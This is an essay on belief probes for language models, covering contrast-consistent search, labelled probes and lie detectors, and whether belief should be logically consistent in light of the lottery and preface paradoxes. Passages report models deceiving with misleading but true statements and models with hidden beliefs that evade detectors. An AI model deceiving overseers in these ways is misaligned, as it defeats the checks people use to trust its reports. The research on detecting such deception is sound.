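# Should probes for a language model's beliefs expect logical closure and consistency?

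## Belief probes and the consistency they assume

A belief probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations and outputs whether, or how strongly, the model takes a statement to be true. Researchers build these probes because the text a model writes can differ from the information it holds. They train some probes on statements that people have labeled true or false. They train others without labels, by searching the activations for a feature that gives opposite values to a statement and its negation, as logic requires. This search assumes that beliefs are consistent in the way truths are. Philosophers debated this assumption long before language models existed, and several reject it.

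### Activations and probes

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. It splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. A series of layers then transforms these lists, and each layer can mix in information from other tokens. The intermediate lists are the model's activations. After the last layer, the network outputs a probability for every token that might come next. In the most common design, information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so only the final token's activations can reflect the whole statement. Probes usually read the final token's activation at a single chosen layer.

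The probe itself is a separate and much smaller model. In its simplest form, the linear probe, it computes

p(x) = σ(θ·φ(x) + b)

where x is the statement, φ(x) is its activation, θ is a list of weights (one for each number in the activation) and b is a constant. The function σ, the sigmoid, squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. Training adjusts θ and b and leaves the language model as it was. Geometrically, θ picks out a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far along that direction a statement lies. The probe never sees the words. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, compare the procedure to looking at a brain scan of someone who is considering a claim, and inferring from the scan alone whether the person believes it.

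Researchers have successfully used probes to recover grammatical features of sentences and the positions of pieces in a game of Othello. It is less certain that language models have beliefs to recover. Sceptics argue that a language model only predicts which words follow which, and so has no need to track truth. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, but humans track truth at least some of the time because doing so helps them reproduce. A model might likewise track truth because doing so helps it predict text. This argument shows that a language model could have beliefs, but not that any particular model does. Levinstein and Herrmann treat that as a question for experiment.

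### Why the model's own words are not enough

Training can lead a model to output false statements in at least two ways, according to *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022). A model trained to imitate human text may learn to repeat common misconceptions. A model trained on human ratings may learn to write whatever looks right to the raters, including errors they cannot detect. Greater capability alone is unlikely to fix either problem, since both come from the training objective.

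Asking a language model what it believes only produces more text from the same process. Economists encourage people to report their beliefs honestly by paying for forecasts under a rule that gives the highest expected payment to a person who reports her real degree of confidence. Herrmann and Levinstein observe that a language model cannot collect the money and may not care about it. But researchers have complete access to the model's internals, which no one has to a human brain. They can read every activation, change it and watch what happens to the output.

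The most obvious use of belief probes is lie detection, since a lie is roughly a statement that the speaker believes to be false. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, points out that many lie detectors are truth probes that flag a model's own output as false. He shows that some models can also deceive reliably with misleading statements that are not false, which such a detector would have no reason to flag. Testing a lie detector requires an independent way to determine what the model believes, and researchers have to improvise one. The lie-detection study in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses the model's ordinary answers as a proxy for its beliefs. It counts a reply as a lie if the model had instructions to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement that it otherwise gets right.

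*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) used a stricter test, with 13 models that had acquired hidden beliefs in training. Cooney confirmed those beliefs in the models' written reasoning. Detectors that read activations or token probabilities did much worse on these models than on models prompted to lie. Cooney concludes that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

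### The trouble with labels

The straightforward way to train a belief probe is to collect statements, label each one true or false, and adjust θ and b until the probe's outputs match the labels. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt a nonlinear probe of this kind on a 33-billion-parameter model. Their statements included "Tripoli is a city in Libya" (true) and "Rome is the name of a country" (false). The probe was right 69% to 97% of the time on subjects absent from its training, depending on the subject and the layer.

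However, such a probe learns to predict the label, which records what the annotator thinks. One of the datasets includes the sentence that humans have five senses, which textbooks repeat but which is not clearly true. Suppose that an annotator marks it true and that the model, having been trained on more physiology, believes it is false. A probe that correctly reported the model's belief would then be penalized, and training would push it towards the annotator's opinion. Even with perfect labels, many other properties coincide with truth on any dataset that people can label with confidence, such as "true and easy to verify online" or "believed by most Westerners". Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) similarly suggest in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* that avoiding human labels may be critical for distinguishing a model's own knowledge from its representation of human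 knowledge.

Even if the annotators never made mistakes, a probe trained on their labels could be accurate without tracking what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine a man who forecasts share prices by asking his uncle, who is always wrong, and predicting the opposite. His forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle, but they are the reverse of what the uncle believes. Similarly, the probe can learn any use of the model's activations that yields correct answers, whether or not the model uses the information that way.

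Labels are also unavailable where people most want help. Nobody can label the answers to questions beyond human ability, and contested questions have no agreed answer. Nobody has labels for what a model believes, as opposed to what is true. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) gives this as the reason a method without labels would be valuable.

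### Contrast-consistent search

Burns and colleagues proposed such a method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), in 2022. CCS trains a probe without labels by requiring the two halves of each contrast pair to get opposite, confident values. A contrast pair is the same question written once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (Fry, Fallows and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "Are cats mammals? Yes." (x+) and "Are cats mammals? No." (x−). The experimenter needs to know only that exactly one half is true, not which one.

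The language model processes both halves, and the experimenter records the activation at the last token of each. These activations differ in two respects. One half ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and one half is true while the other is false. Only the difference in truth is of interest, so the next step, normalisation, tries to remove the difference in wording. The experimenter averages the activations of all the "yes" halves in the dataset and subtracts this average from each of them, then does the same separately for the "no" halves. (Burns and colleagues also rescale the activations, which matters less.)

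In an invented example, activations consist of two numbers instead of thousands. The activation is (3.5, 1.2) for x+ and (−2.3, 1.1) for x−, and the dataset averages are (3.0, 1.0) for "yes" halves and (−2.0, 0.8) for "no" halves. Before normalisation, the first number mostly reflects the final word. Subtracting the averages leaves (0.5, 0.2) for x+ and (−0.3, 0.3) for x−. A probe with weights θ = (2, −1) and b = 0 then gives x+ the value σ(0.8) = 0.69 and x− the value σ(−0.9) = 0.29.

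Training needs a loss, a number that measures how badly the probe is doing and that training then reduces. The CCS loss has two terms. The consistency loss is

[p(x+) − (1 − p(x−))]²

and it is zero when the two values add up to 1. In the example they add up to 0.98, so the consistency loss is only 0.0004. This term alone would be useless, because a probe could satisfy it by answering 0.5 to everything. Burns and colleagues therefore add the confidence loss,

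min{p(x+), p(x−)}²

which is small only when at least one of the two values is close to 0. Here it is 0.29², or about 0.084. Training adds the two terms, averages the sum over all pairs and adjusts θ and b to bring it down. Some possible outputs for one pair, with their losses, are as follows.

| p(x+) | p(x−) | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
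| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.0001 | 0.96 |

The values 0.60 and 0.30 have a lower loss than 0.60 and 0.40, even though only the second pair adds up to 1. Farquhar and colleagues noticed this downward bias and used a corrected, symmetrical loss in their own experiments. The pull towards extremes is more important. In the invented case, multiplying both weights by five changes the outputs from 0.69 and 0.29 to 0.98 and 0.01 and reduces the loss from 0.084 to about 0.0002, without changing anything in the language model. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the outputs cannot be the model's degrees of confidence, and that CCS can at best recover which statements the model believes outright.

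To get an answer, one averages the two estimates that the answer is "yes", p(x+) and 1 − p(x−). In the example the average is ½(0.69 + 0.71) = 0.70, which is above 0.5, so the answer is "yes". Fry and colleagues point out that this rule is equivalent to choosing the half of the pair with the higher value, regardless of the absolute size of the outputs. They also found a case in which the more confident-looking probe was right 52% of the time and the less confident-looking one 98%, and they advise against reading the outputs as probabilities.

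The loss is the same whether x+ gets 0.99 and x− gets 0.01 or the other way round, so CCS sorts answers into two groups but doesn't identify which group is true. For their evaluation, Burns and colleagues chose the assignment with the higher accuracy on the test questions. They also describe a way to identify the true group without labels. If two statements come from opposite groups, one must be false, so their conjunction ("A and B") must also be false, and the group that contains the conjunction is the false one. This works only if the model can evaluate conjunctions.

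### The 2022 results

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models and ten datasets, which ranged from the sentiment of film reviews to common-sense reasoning. A readout is a way of extracting a value from a model, such as a probe, the probability of the next token, or a number that the model states. They compared CCS with a readout that picks the answer with the higher next-token probability, adjusted so that the two answers come out equally often. On average, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, the adjusted next-token readout 67.2%, and a probe with access to labels 83.7%. These averages leave out one model, whose training had included most of the test datasets. CCS also depended less on the wording of the prompt than the next-token readout did. On GPT-J, the only model with the now-standard forward-only design, CCS was right only 61.7% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.

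In the experiment that drew the most attention, Burns and colleagues tried to mislead the models by putting a string of absurd answers before each question, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. For one model, UnifiedQA, the accuracy of the next-token readout fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the probe found what the model held true despite what it said. The prefix hardly affected most of the other models, and Burns and colleagues report that a prefix of correct answers had a similar effect. The strangeness of the prompt may therefore explain the drop better than imitation of falsehood.

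Later work disputes what these numbers show. Levinstein and Herrmann trained CCS probes on plain factual sentences and their negations, and got accuracies between 50% and 57%. Farquhar and colleagues proved that arbitrary features can satisfy the CCS loss, and argued from experiments that the method finds whatever feature is most prominent. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, retested CCS and several related methods on newer models with harder, messier datasets, and found none of them reliable.

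### Truth, credence and binary belief

The constraint itself raises a separate question, which would remain even if CCS had worked perfectly. Stating that question clearly requires distinguishing three things that people tend to conflate when they use the word "belief".

The first is truth. A truth assignment labels every statement either true or false and obeys classical logic, as if it described one possible world. If it labels "the museum is open" true and "the museum is free" false, it must label "the museum is open and free" false and "the museum is not free" true.

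A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Someone about to toss a fair coin has a credence of 0.5 in heads. Credences are probabilistically coherent if they obey the axioms of probability, which require, for instance, that the credences in heads and in not-heads add to 1. Someone can be undecided and still have coherent credences. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024), which proposes extensions of CCS, gives the example of a set of probes that all assign heads a probability of 50% and so express a coherent belief.

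Binary belief is all or nothing, so a person either believes that the shop is open or does not. If she does not, she may believe that it is closed or have no view. The Lockean thesis is one way to connect binary belief with credence. On this thesis, to believe a statement is to have a credence in it at or above some threshold below 1. If the threshold is 0.9, someone with a credence of 0.95 that her train will run believes that it will.

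There are two kinds of logical requirement on binary belief. The first is consistency, which restricts the beliefs someone may hold together. Pairwise consistency requires that no two beliefs contradict each other, which rules out believing both that the shop is open and that it is closed. Joint consistency is stronger and requires that all of a believer's beliefs could be true together. Suppose a detective believes that Anna or Ben took the key, that Anna did not take it, and that Ben did not take it. Any two of these beliefs could be true together, but all three could not.

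Closure requires a believer to believe certain consequences of what she already believes. Under single-premise closure, anyone who believes a statement also believes whatever that statement alone entails, so someone who believes that Rex is a black dog also believes that Rex is a dog. Under conjunction closure, anyone who believes A and believes B also believes "A and B", so someone who believes that a shop is open and believes that it sells bread also believes that it is open and sells bread. Conjunction closure seems reasonable for two beliefs but is harder to accept for a thousand.

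### A constraint on truth, a probe for belief

Burns and colleagues justify their loss as a description of truth. They argue that truth obeys consistency rules that little else represented inside a language model is likely to obey, and they use the rule that a clear-cut question cannot have both "yes" and "no" as its answer. They explain the confidence loss as a form of the law of excluded middle, the principle that every statement is either true or false. They measure success by the share of questions answered correctly, which also concerns truth. All of this is sound as an account of truth.

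People who use the method mostly want to detect beliefs. Burns and colleagues say they are searching for a model's internal "beliefs" or "knowledge". *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) presents CCS as a way to extract "latent factual beliefs" and calls the probe's output a belief score. Farquhar and colleagues interpret the underlying hypothesis as being about credences that follow the laws of probability, while Levinstein and Herrmann think the outputs could reveal only binary beliefs. The same loss function has therefore been used to test for all three.

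If a model is confident and right about everything in a dataset, its beliefs match the truth assignment there and are therefore just as consistent. The two differ where the model is unsure or mistaken, which is also where a belief probe would be most useful. For example, the number of stars in the Milky Way is either even or odd, but a sensible credence that it is even is about 0.5, and a sensible person believes neither that statement nor its negation. A probe that reported 0.5 for both the statement and its negation would incur a CCS loss of 0.25, the highest possible for a probabilistically coherent pair of values.

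Herrmann and Levinstein include coherence among their requirements for calling something in a model a belief. They ask that credences satisfy the axioms of probability and that binary beliefs be "logically consistent or near enough". They add that coherence comes in degrees and that humans are not perfectly coherent. This treats inconsistency as a flaw that a better believer would have less of. The lottery paradox suggests that inconsistency need not be a flaw, since someone can reasonably believe of each ticket that it will lose and also believe that one will win. If rational beliefs need not be consistent, it is unclear how much consistency we should require of the beliefs a probe finds.

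## The lottery and the preface: can inconsistent beliefs be rational?

The philosopher Henry Kyburg published the lottery paradox in 1961, and Makinson (1965) introduced the preface paradox in *The Paradox of the Preface*. Each paradox derives a contradiction from three principles about rational belief that seem plausible on their own, so at least one must be false.

### The lottery

The three principles are as follows.

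1. Sufficiency: it is rational to believe a statement if it is rational to have a credence in it at or above some threshold below 1.
2. Conjunction closure: if it is rational to believe A and rational to believe B, it is rational to believe "A and B".
3. No contradictions: it is never rational to believe a statement that one knows to be a contradiction.

Sufficiency is one half of the Lockean thesis. The other half is that a high credence is also necessary for rational belief.

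Let the threshold be 0.95, and take a fair lottery with 100 tickets, exactly one of which will win. The argument then runs:

4. Ticket 1 has a probability of 0.99 of losing, so by sufficiency it is rational to believe that it will lose. The same goes for each of the other 99 tickets.
5. By conjunction closure, it is rational to believe that tickets 1 and 2 will both lose, then that tickets 1, 2 and 3 will all lose, and eventually that all 100 will lose.
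6. It is rational to believe that one ticket will win, because the rules guarantee it.
7. By conjunction closure again, it is rational to believe that every ticket will lose and one will win. This is a contradiction, which the third principle forbids.

Each ticket added in step 5 lowers the probability of the conjunction by 0.01, so the probability drops below the threshold at the sixth ticket and ends at 0. A stricter threshold doesn't help, because a large enough lottery always brings the problem back, as Kyburg explains in *Probabilistic Acceptance* (2013, written in the 1990s). With a threshold of 0.999, the lottery needs 1,000 tickets.

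### The preface

An author has carefully checked every claim in her new book and believes each of them. She later found mistakes in all of her earlier books, so she admits in the preface that this one must contain mistakes too. Both attitudes seem reasonable, but her beliefs cannot all be true.

Makinson's paradox does not depend on exact probabilities, but numbers make the comparison with the lottery easier. Suppose that the book makes 300 independent claims and that the author has a credence of 0.99 in each. The probability that all of them are true is 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times, or about 0.05. With the same three principles and the same threshold, the argument is:

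4. By sufficiency, it is rational for the author to believe each of the 300 claims.
5. By conjunction closure, it is rational for her to believe that all 300 are true.
6. The probability that at least one claim is false is about 0.951, so by sufficiency it is rational for her to believe that too.
7. By conjunction closure, it is rational for her to believe that all the claims are true and at least one is false.

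Silva (2024), in *The Lockean Thesis*, points out that the preface is also a problem for the other half of the Lockean thesis. Step 5 makes it rational to believe the whole book, but the author's credence in it is only 0.05. If rational belief requires a high credence, step 5 is unacceptable even before anyone derives a contradiction.

Philosophers have not agreed on a solution. In his edited collection *Lotteries, Knowledge, and Rational Belief*, Douven reports that the earliest response was to reject conjunction closure. Most philosophers later decided that this gave up too much, and questioned sufficiency instead.

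### Is high probability enough?

The least drastic change to sufficiency keeps it for most statements but makes an exception for lottery tickets. A rule that does this is surprisingly hard to write. Keith Lehrer proposed accepting a probable statement only if it is more probable than its competitors. In a fair lottery the tickets are tied, so his rule doesn't let us accept that any particular ticket will lose. Kyburg breaks the tie by making each ticket slightly more likely to win than the one before it. Lehrer's rule then lets us accept that ticket 1 will lose, then that ticket 2 will lose, and so on until only the last ticket is left. We end up believing that the last ticket will win, although its chance may be barely more than 1%.

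Another rule is to go through the probable statements one at a time and accept each one that is consistent with those already accepted. The result depends on the order. Someone who goes from ticket 1 to ticket 100 concludes that ticket 100 will win, but would conclude that ticket 1 will win if they went in reverse.

John Pollock's rule excludes a probable statement if it belongs to a minimally inconsistent set of probable statements, meaning a set whose members cannot all be true but would be consistent if any one were removed. In a lottery with 100 tickets and one winner, the 100 statements "ticket 1 will lose", "ticket 2 will lose" and so on form such a set together with the statement that one ticket will win. Douven and Williamson (2006), in *Generalizing the Lottery Paradox*, show that this rule excludes far too much. Suppose that a traveller has a credence of 0.97 that her train will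 run. The lottery has nothing to do with the train, but she can form a statement for each ticket, such as "either the train will not run or ticket 1 will lose". Each of these 100 statements has a probability of at least 0.99, because the ticket's chance of losing is already 0.99. Now add "the train will run". If all 101 statements were true, every ticket would lose, which is impossible, but removing any one of them makes the rest consistent. Pollock's rule therefore forbids the traveller to believe that her train will run, and the same construction excludes every other statement that is less than certain.

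Douven and Williamson also prove a result that covers every rule that depends only on probabilities and logical relations, however complicated. Suppose there are three equally likely possibilities, and the rule permits belief in a statement that is true only in possibilities 1 and 2. A statement true only in 1 and 3 and a statement true only in 2 and 3 have the same probability as the first, and nothing in their logical relations sets them apart from it, so the rule must permit belief in them too. But the three statements cannot all be true, so conjunction closure leads to belief in a contradiction. The same reasoning works for any finite number of equally likely possibilities. Rules of this kind must therefore either rule out belief in anything short of certain or permit belief in contradictions.

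Real possibilities are rarely finite in number and equally likely. Douven and Williamson answer that the possibilities only need enough detail to settle the questions at hand, and that a good solution should at least work in simple cases. Smith, in *A Generalised Lottery Paradox for Infinite Probability Spaces*, argues that a very similar result holds under much weaker assumptions. *The Lottery Paradox Generalized?*, a reply to Douven and Williamson, denies that their general result shows as much as they claim. Either way, the result does not exclude rules that depend on something other than probability and logic, such as the kind of evidence a person has.

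Dana Nelkin defends a rule of that sort in Douven's collection. She holds that it is never rational to believe a statement solely because it has a high statistical probability. Nelkin believes that she will be in Munich next month, because she has made plans and seen the receipt for her flight. Airlines sometimes cancel flights, so this belief is more likely to be wrong than the belief that a particular ticket in a million-ticket lottery will lose. She still thinks the first belief is rational and the second is not.

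According to Nelkin, the difference appears when such a belief turns out to be false. If she reads in the newspapers that a vote in Parliament was postponed and then learns that it took place after all, she has to reject something she relied on, such as the accuracy of the report. But if her lottery ticket wins, she has nothing to reject, because the odds were what she thought. She concludes that statistical evidence does not connect a belief with the fact that would make it true, which good reasons should do. She adds that someone who believed that a ticket would lose could not rationally buy it, whereas someone who believed only that it would very probably lose might.

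Blame follows a similar pattern. Littlejohn (2024), in *Are There Counterexamples to the Consistency Principle?*, compares two kinds of evidence that Uncle Vic attacked a prison guard. In one case, Aunt Agnes writes that she saw him do it. In the other, we know only that he was in the yard and that all but one of the prisoners there took part. If there were 1,000 prisoners, the second kind makes his guilt 99.9% likely, which is probably more than a letter can do. Yet most philosophers who write about such cases think we may blame Vic on the basis of the letter but not the statistics.

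These examples make a good case that high probability is not enough for everything we do with beliefs, but it is less clear whether it is enough for rational belief. Most philosophers agree that we do not know that a lottery ticket will lose. Richard Foley, who gave the Lockean thesis its name, attributes this to the requirements for knowledge and thinks a belief can be rational without meeting them. Nelkin's rule is also hard to reconcile with scientific practice. Kyburg notes that scientists routinely accept that a hypothesis is false when it fails a test that true hypotheses fail no more than 1% of the time.

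### Does rational belief extend to conjunctions?

Kyburg and Foley keep sufficiency and reject conjunction closure. Foley appeals to the Lockean thesis. Confidence in a conjunction is usually lower than confidence in its parts, so a person can be confident enough to believe each part but not the whole. Silva gives the example of 12 independent claims, each with a probability of 0.9. The probability that all 12 are true is about 0.28, so under conjunction closure we would have to believe a claim that is much more likely to be false than true.

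Kyburg reaches the same conclusion from the role of belief in decisions. On his account, to accept a statement is to treat it as true within some range of decisions, without considering the odds. If the potential loss and gain in each of those decisions differ by a factor of at most three, a probability of 0.75 is as good as certainty. A statement with a probability of 0.99 can support decisions with ratios up to about 100 to 1. The conjunction of two such statements may have a probability of only 0.98, which supports ratios up to about 50 to 1. Someone whose decisions involve ratios of 80 to 1 can therefore rely on each statement separately but not on both at once.

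However, reasoning seems to need conjunction closure. We draw two conclusions from our evidence, then combine them to reach a third. Douven and Williamson ask what use such reasoning would be if we could not freely rely on earlier conclusions. Assertion raises a similar problem, since an author who said that she stood by each sentence of her book but not by all of them together would sound evasive. But authors say roughly this whenever they apologize for any remaining errors, and readers do not find it strange.

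Lissia and Sprenger (2024), in *The Epistemic and the Deontic Preface Paradox*, show that giving up conjunction closure is not enough to escape the paradox. Suppose the book has only three claims, A, B and C, and the author believes each of them but also believes that they are not all true. In classical logic, that last belief is equivalent to "if A, then if B, then not C", where "if A, then B" means only that A is false or B is true. The author believes A, so she can infer "if B, then not C". She believes B, so she can infer "not C", which contradicts her belief in C. The argument uses only modus ponens, the rule that takes us from "A" and "if A, then B" to "B", and never combines two beliefs into a conjunction. The same argument works with 300 claims. Anyone who keeps sufficiency therefore also has to restrict modus ponens, one of the most basic rules of reasoning.

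Restricting conjunction closure to consistent conjunctions would still permit improbable beliefs in the lottery. It is consistent to suppose that tickets 1 to 99 will all lose, so the restricted principle would permit that belief, which amounts to believing that ticket 100 will win. The same reasoning would permit believing of any other ticket that it will win. Douven and Williamson generalize this point too, showing that the restriction can make it rational to believe statements that are almost certainly false.

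Kyburg answers that we can still reason from one belief to its consequences, because whatever a statement entails is at least as probable as the statement itself. Combining a few beliefs is also fairly safe. If two statements each have a probability of 0.99, their conjunction has a probability of at least 0.98. The risk of error becomes serious only when we combine many beliefs, which explains why conjunction closure seems obvious for two beliefs and doubtful for 300. Makinson takes a similar view in *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes* (2012), where he partly rehabilitates conjunction as a "lossy" rule. Lissia and Sprenger object that whether we may combine beliefs would then depend on their probabilities. Much of the appeal of binary belief is that it lets us reason without tracking probabilities.

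### Can anyone rationally believe a contradiction?

Hardly anyone rejects the third principle. A contradiction has a probability of 0, so it falls below any threshold a Lockean might choose. In classical logic it also entails every other statement, so a person who believed a contradiction and all its consequences would believe everything. Graham Priest has argued that some contradictions are rational to believe, but Lissia and Sprenger reply that his view is easier to defend for vague statements, or for paradoxical ones like "this sentence is false", than for the claims in a history book.

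The third principle only rules out believing a single statement that contradicts itself, which Kyburg calls strong inconsistency. It still allows weak inconsistency, which is holding many beliefs that cannot all be true together. Once we give up conjunction closure, the lottery leads only to weak inconsistency, which he thinks is often reasonable. Pairwise consistency still holds, since no one with coherent credences can be more than 50% confident of both a statement and its negation.

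The dispute is therefore about joint consistency. Nelkin's version of the lottery paradox makes this explicit by replacing conjunction closure with the assumption that it cannot be rational to hold beliefs that one recognizes as inconsistent. Anyone who accepts sufficiency must deny that assumption.

Kyburg argues that inconsistent beliefs can be rational, using an example from science. In a series of about a thousand measurements, we can be confident that each individual measurement is accurate to within three standard deviations, and also that at least one is not. (If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the probabilities are 99.7% and about 93%.) The usual advice to someone with inconsistent beliefs is to find the false one and drop it. We can't do that here, because we have no way to tell which measurements are inaccurate, and discarding them all would be worse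 than keeping a few bad ones.

### Why the preface is harder to dismiss

Nelkin responds to the lottery paradox by denying that it is rational to believe of any ticket that it will lose. This gives up little, since we can still believe that each ticket will very probably lose. The same response to the preface paradox would deny that the author can rationally believe the claims in her book. But her evidence for them is not merely statistical. She has read the documents and checked her sources, as careful people do for most of what they believe. Silva's version of the paradox replaces the book with 1,000 memories of what a person did last year. If it is not rational to believe the book's claims or these memories, very little is rational to believe.

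The other ways of restoring consistency are no better. Littlejohn considers a host whose friends each write an interesting fact in his visitors' book, until the last friend writes that one of the earlier entries is mistaken. At least one entry must then be false, because if all the others are true, the last one is false. Giving up all his beliefs about the entries would be excessively sceptical, and giving up a few at random would be arbitrary. He can't give up only the false one, because he doesn't know which it is. Refusing to believe the last friend would be dogmatic, since she is as trustworthy as the others.

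The host has testimony that the visitors' book contains an error, so a defender of consistency can't dismiss his evidence as merely statistical. The defender could say that about the author of the preface, whose evidence of an error is her past record and the number of claims in her book. By Nelkin's rule, she should then believe only that an error is very probable, which is consistent with everything in the book. But if the host may believe what his other friends wrote, it is hard to see why he may not believe the last one.

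Pollock attributed the difference between the two paradoxes to how the statements depend on one another. In the lottery, if one ticket loses, the others become more likely to win, whereas the claims in a book can be independent. Kyburg replied that in many real lotteries the tickets are independent too, and the paradox still arises. Foley's explanation is more convincing. An author can know most of the claims in her book, but no one knows before the draw that a given ticket will lose.

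### Littlejohn's defence of inconsistency

Littlejohn accepts that statistical evidence is not enough for belief, so he cannot defend inconsistent beliefs the way Kyburg does. He is interested in the kind of belief a person must have to be upset that something has happened, rather than just afraid that it has. On his view, such a belief is rational if it is likely enough to be knowledge. This rules out believing that a particular lottery ticket will lose, but it allows an author to believe the claims in her book.

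His main example is a series of 100 letters from reliable relatives, each reporting the death of a different person. The reader has a credence of 0.95 in each report, and the reports are independent. Grief and belief both seem appropriate in every case. Yet the reader should expect about five of the letters to be wrong, and the probability that at least one is wrong is over 99%. Anyone who thinks ordinary testimony can justify belief has to accept that each of these beliefs can be justified even though at least one is almost certainly false.

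Now suppose that a reliable source tells the reader that exactly one letter is wrong. The expected number of errors falls from five to one, and the reader's credence in each report rises from 0.95 to 0.99. Yet if rational beliefs must be jointly consistent, the reader could rationally believe all the letters before this good news but not after it. Littlejohn finds this implausible, because if expecting five errors does not undermine the beliefs, being convinced that there is exactly one should not either.

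Defenders of consistency have to explain why learning of one error does more damage than expecting five. Martin Smith has tried to explain this with a legal case. Suppose that 100 people carried televisions out of a shop during a riot and that only one of them had paid. If the evidence were good enough to convict one of them, it would be good enough to convict them all, but convicting them all would mean deliberately convicting an innocent person. By analogy, believing every letter would mean deliberately believing something false.

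Littlejohn replies that knowing that someone in a group is innocent differs from knowing of a particular person that he is innocent. He compares this with a choice between two ways of destroying a comet. If we use a missile, a man called Bob will certainly lose his arm. If we use a laser, it will release dust that kills one of 40 million Californians at random. Bob has a stronger complaint than any single Californian, who faces only a 1 in 40 million risk. Some moral philosophers think we should compare individual complaints in this way rather than add them up. Littlejohn does not endorse that view of ethics, but he suggests a similar one for beliefs. For each letter, we should ask whether believing it is better than suspending judgment, and facts about the whole collection matter only if they change the answer for that letter.

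Smith could answer this reply by denying that we should assess beliefs one at a time. The comparison between five expected errors and one known error is a stronger argument, because it starts from something both sides accept. But it relies on the assumption that, other things being equal, a belief is more rational the less likely it is to be false. This assumption is false on some theories of belief, including Smith's theory of normic support, on which evidence justifies a belief if the belief's falsity would require a special explanation.

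### Keeping half of the Lockean thesis

Lissia and Sprenger try to keep as much of the original picture as possible. They accept that a high credence is sufficient for rational belief but deny that it is necessary. They also restrict conjunction closure. From belief in A and belief in B, we may infer belief in "A and B" unless we believe that "A and B" is false. They restrict modus ponens in the same way.

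They arrive at this rule through a parallel problem about obligations. Laura is a perfectionist historian whose therapist advises her to leave one deliberate mistake in her new book. She has good reason to follow this advice, but for each claim in the book, she also has good reason to report it correctly. If she could combine all these obligations, she would be obliged to do something impossible. Logicians who study conflicting obligations have proposed that we may combine two of them only if it is permissible to fulfil both. Lissia and Sprenger apply the same idea to belief, replacing "permissible" with "not disbelieved".

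Because of the restricted rule, they have to give up the other half of the Lockean thesis, that rational belief requires high credence. Suppose the threshold is 0.95 and a person has credence 0.96 in each of two independent statements. She believes both. Their conjunction has a probability of about 0.92, and she has no reason to disbelieve it, so under the rule she believes it too. But 0.92 is below the threshold, so this belief would be irrational if high credence were necessary.

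In the preface, the rule allows the author to keep combining claims until she reaches a conjunction that she disbelieves. Sufficiency requires her to disbelieve any conjunction with a probability of 0.05 or less. In the book with 300 claims, the probability falls that low only when she adds the 299th claim. If she disbelieves nothing else, she will believe that claims 1 to 298 are all true, although the probability of this is only just above 0.05. She will believe the same of any other set of 298 claims. Lissia and Sprenger think it is reasonable to accept beliefs of this sort in order to be able to reason with what one believes. This seems a serious drawback, especially since anyone who acted on such a belief would almost certainly be making a mistake.

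For the lottery they add the condition that no one should believe a statement less probable than its negation. With 100 tickets, a person who follows all their rules will believe of any 49 tickets that they will all lose, and of any 51 that one of them will win. Her beliefs are still jointly inconsistent, since she believes that tickets 1 to 49 will lose, that tickets 50 to 98 will lose, and that tickets 99 and 100 will each lose. She also cannot suspend judgment about whether the winning ticket is among the first 51, even though the odds are almost even.

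## Which logical laws hold of truth, credence and threshold belief

Someone can hold the jointly inconsistent beliefs in the lottery and preface paradoxes while her credences obey every axiom of probability. Those axioms still rule out many other combinations, such as believing both a statement and its negation. The table below gives the status of six logical laws for truth, credence and threshold belief. All six hold of truth, three hold of coherent credences, and two hold of threshold belief.

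Threshold belief is binary belief as the Lockean thesis describes it. We assume that the believer's credences are coherent and that her threshold, t, is above 0.5 and below 1. *Belief as Willingness to Bet* (van Eijck and Renne, 2014) interprets such thresholds in terms of betting. For example, someone offered a bet that costs $3 and pays $5 if a statement is true expects to profit if her credence in the statement is above 0.6. A threshold of 0.6 therefore picks out the statements on which she would take that bet.

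In the table, P(A) is the credence in A. For the last law, truth and belief count as 1, and falsehood and lack of belief count as 0.

| Law | Truth assignments | Coherent credences | Threshold belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one of p and not-p | Holds | Fails, but P(p) + P(not-p) = 1 | Fails: she may believe neither |
| Never both p and not-p | Holds | Holds: they cannot both be above 0.5 | Holds |
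| Single-premise closure | Holds | Holds: a consequence is at least as probable as its premise | Holds |
| Conjunction closure | Holds | Fails: "A and B" can be less probable than A and than B | Fails |
| Joint consistency | Holds | Fails, but if n statements cannot all be true, their credences add up to at most n − 1 | Fails, but no n beliefs are inconsistent if t is above (n − 1)/n |
| Additivity: if A and B cannot both be true, the value of "A or B" is the sum of their values | Holds | Holds | Fails |

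### Truth, and the laws that survive

A truth assignment describes one possible world. In any world exactly one of p and not-p is true, which gives the first two laws. A entails C if C is true in every world where A is true, so whatever follows from a true statement is also true. A conjunction is true whenever both of its parts are. The statements labeled true are consistent because they are all true in the same world. If A and B cannot both be true, "A or B" is true when one of them is true and false when neither is, so its value is the sum of theirs.

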